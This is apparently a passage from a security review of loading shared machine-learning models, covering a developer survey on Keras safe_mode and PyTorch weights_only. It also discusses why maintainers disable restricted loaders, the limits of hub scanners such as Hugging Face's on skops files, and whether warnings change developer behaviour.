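Participants saw four short scripts that loaded a shared model. They rated how comfortable they would feel with each one, from 1 to 10, and gave reasons for any discomfort. They could choose from a list that included ethical concerns, biased data and security risks, or write their own.

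| Setting in the script | Average comfort | Participants worried about arbitrary code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, `safe_mode=False` | 4.5 | 44 (83%) |
| Keras, `safe_mode=True` | 7.8 | 8 (15%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=False` | 5.9 | 28 (53%) |
| PyTorch, `weights_only=True` | 7.0 | 13 (25%) |

Both settings raised comfort by a statistically significant amount (p = 3.14 × 10⁻⁹ for Keras and 0.0054 for PyTorch), and the effect was about twice as large for Keras as for PyTorch.

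A malicious file could run arbitrary code in both of the unprotected scripts, but 44 people worried about this with Keras and only 28 with PyTorch. The names of the settings are a likely reason. Turning off "safe mode" sounds dangerous, while `weights_only=False` sounds as if the program will just load more of the model.

With protection turned on, participants trusted Keras more than PyTorch, despite the flaws in safe mode described in the previous section. However, participants learned from the survey that the protected PyTorch script needed a separate model definition, possibly from shared code. Using shared code is a real risk, which may explain some of the difference.

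The survey did not ask directly whether participants took "safe" as a guarantee, and an average of 7.8 leaves some room for doubt. But 40 of the 44 participants from outside cybersecurity, and five of the nine security specialists, did not mention arbitrary code as a concern when safe mode was on. Some may have known about the risk and thought it too small to list. Still, most participants seem to have considered the problem more or less solved, although it remained in versions of Keras without the fixes.

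Of the 53 participants, 39 (74%) also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans models, such as Hugging Face. This is reasonable up to a point, because the scanners catch most of the familiar malware. It is less reasonable for formats that none of the scanners can read, such as skops, where Hugging Face labelled a malicious file "Safe".

With only 53 respondents, the true share of developers worried about code with safe mode on could be anywhere from about 8% to 27%, even if the sample had been random. It was not, and people who answer a survey on social media may differ from other developers. The scripts also came in pairs that differed mainly in one setting, which makes the setting easier to notice than in a real project, where it is one word in a long program that somebody else may have written.

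Digregorio and colleagues want developers to stop using labels that overstate what a feature can do. This is good advice for the protected setting, but it may not alert people to the risk of turning that setting off. `weights_only` is already a plain description, and nearly half of the study's participants did not mention code execution when it was off. Naming the dangerous option after the danger would help. Skops did something like this when it added an option called `allow_pickle`, though the name only helps people who know what pickle can do. Even a name as clear as `trust_remote_code` has not prevented misunderstandings.

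### What people do when protection gets in the way

Survey opinions do not show how people act when a model they need will not load. Kellas and colleagues report that convenience and pressure from users lead library maintainers to turn off PyTorch's restricted loader, and they give the flair library as an example.

Maintainers who turn off the protection may understand the risk well. If they leave it on, their users' models stop working and users complain the same day. If they turn it off, most users will never encounter a malicious model, and any harm falls on someone else. A longer list of permitted callables would change this behavior, whereas better information about pickle would have little effect.

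In the notice about the new default, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki also asked users to turn the protection off by setting `weights_only=False` when loading files that store a whole model object.

In the PyTorch forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, a user tried to keep the protection on by permitting a NumPy function, but the file still would not load. The error message listed two remedies for trusted files, and the first was to turn the protection off. People might choose that option because it takes one attempt, while permitting callables can take several, but one thread is not enough to tell how many do.

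Users can also turn off the restricted loader without editing any code. PyTorch's *Miscellaneous Environment Variables* (2025) describes a variable that restores unrestricted loading wherever a program does not choose a setting itself. Another variable forces the restricted loader on, even if the program chooses otherwise.

Some maintainers have moved toward safer loading. onnxruntime's *Use weights_only for torch.load checkpoints* makes two scripts in Microsoft's software for running models use the restricted loader where possible. This protects people with PyTorch versions older than 2.6, which leave it off by default. Maintainers seem willing to use the protection when their files work with it, which is easy to arrange for plain weights and hard for a library like flair.

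People are also slow to update. Digregorio and colleagues counted about two million downloads of two 2023 versions of Keras in the three weeks after version 3.9.0 came out. Survey answers about safe mode don't show which version of it a person has.

### Do warnings change what people do?

Siddiq and colleagues argue that technical defences alone do not change developers' behaviour, because unsafe code is common on Hugging Face despite its scanners and warnings. Their data does not really test this. The scanners they tried reported nothing in the Python code that runs during loading, so the developers who wrote that code probably had no scan warning to ignore.

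The flair model discussed earlier is popular despite its suspicious imports. Its users may have seen the warning and carried on, or they may have loaded the model by name without ever opening its page, in which case a more alarming label would not help them.

Hugging Face could find out which explanation is right. When it added JFrog's scanner in March 2025, some existing models presumably got a worse label even though their files had not changed. The company could compare these models' downloads before and after the new label with those of similar models whose labels stayed the same. It would need to count website downloads separately from downloads by programs, because only website visitors could have seen the new label.
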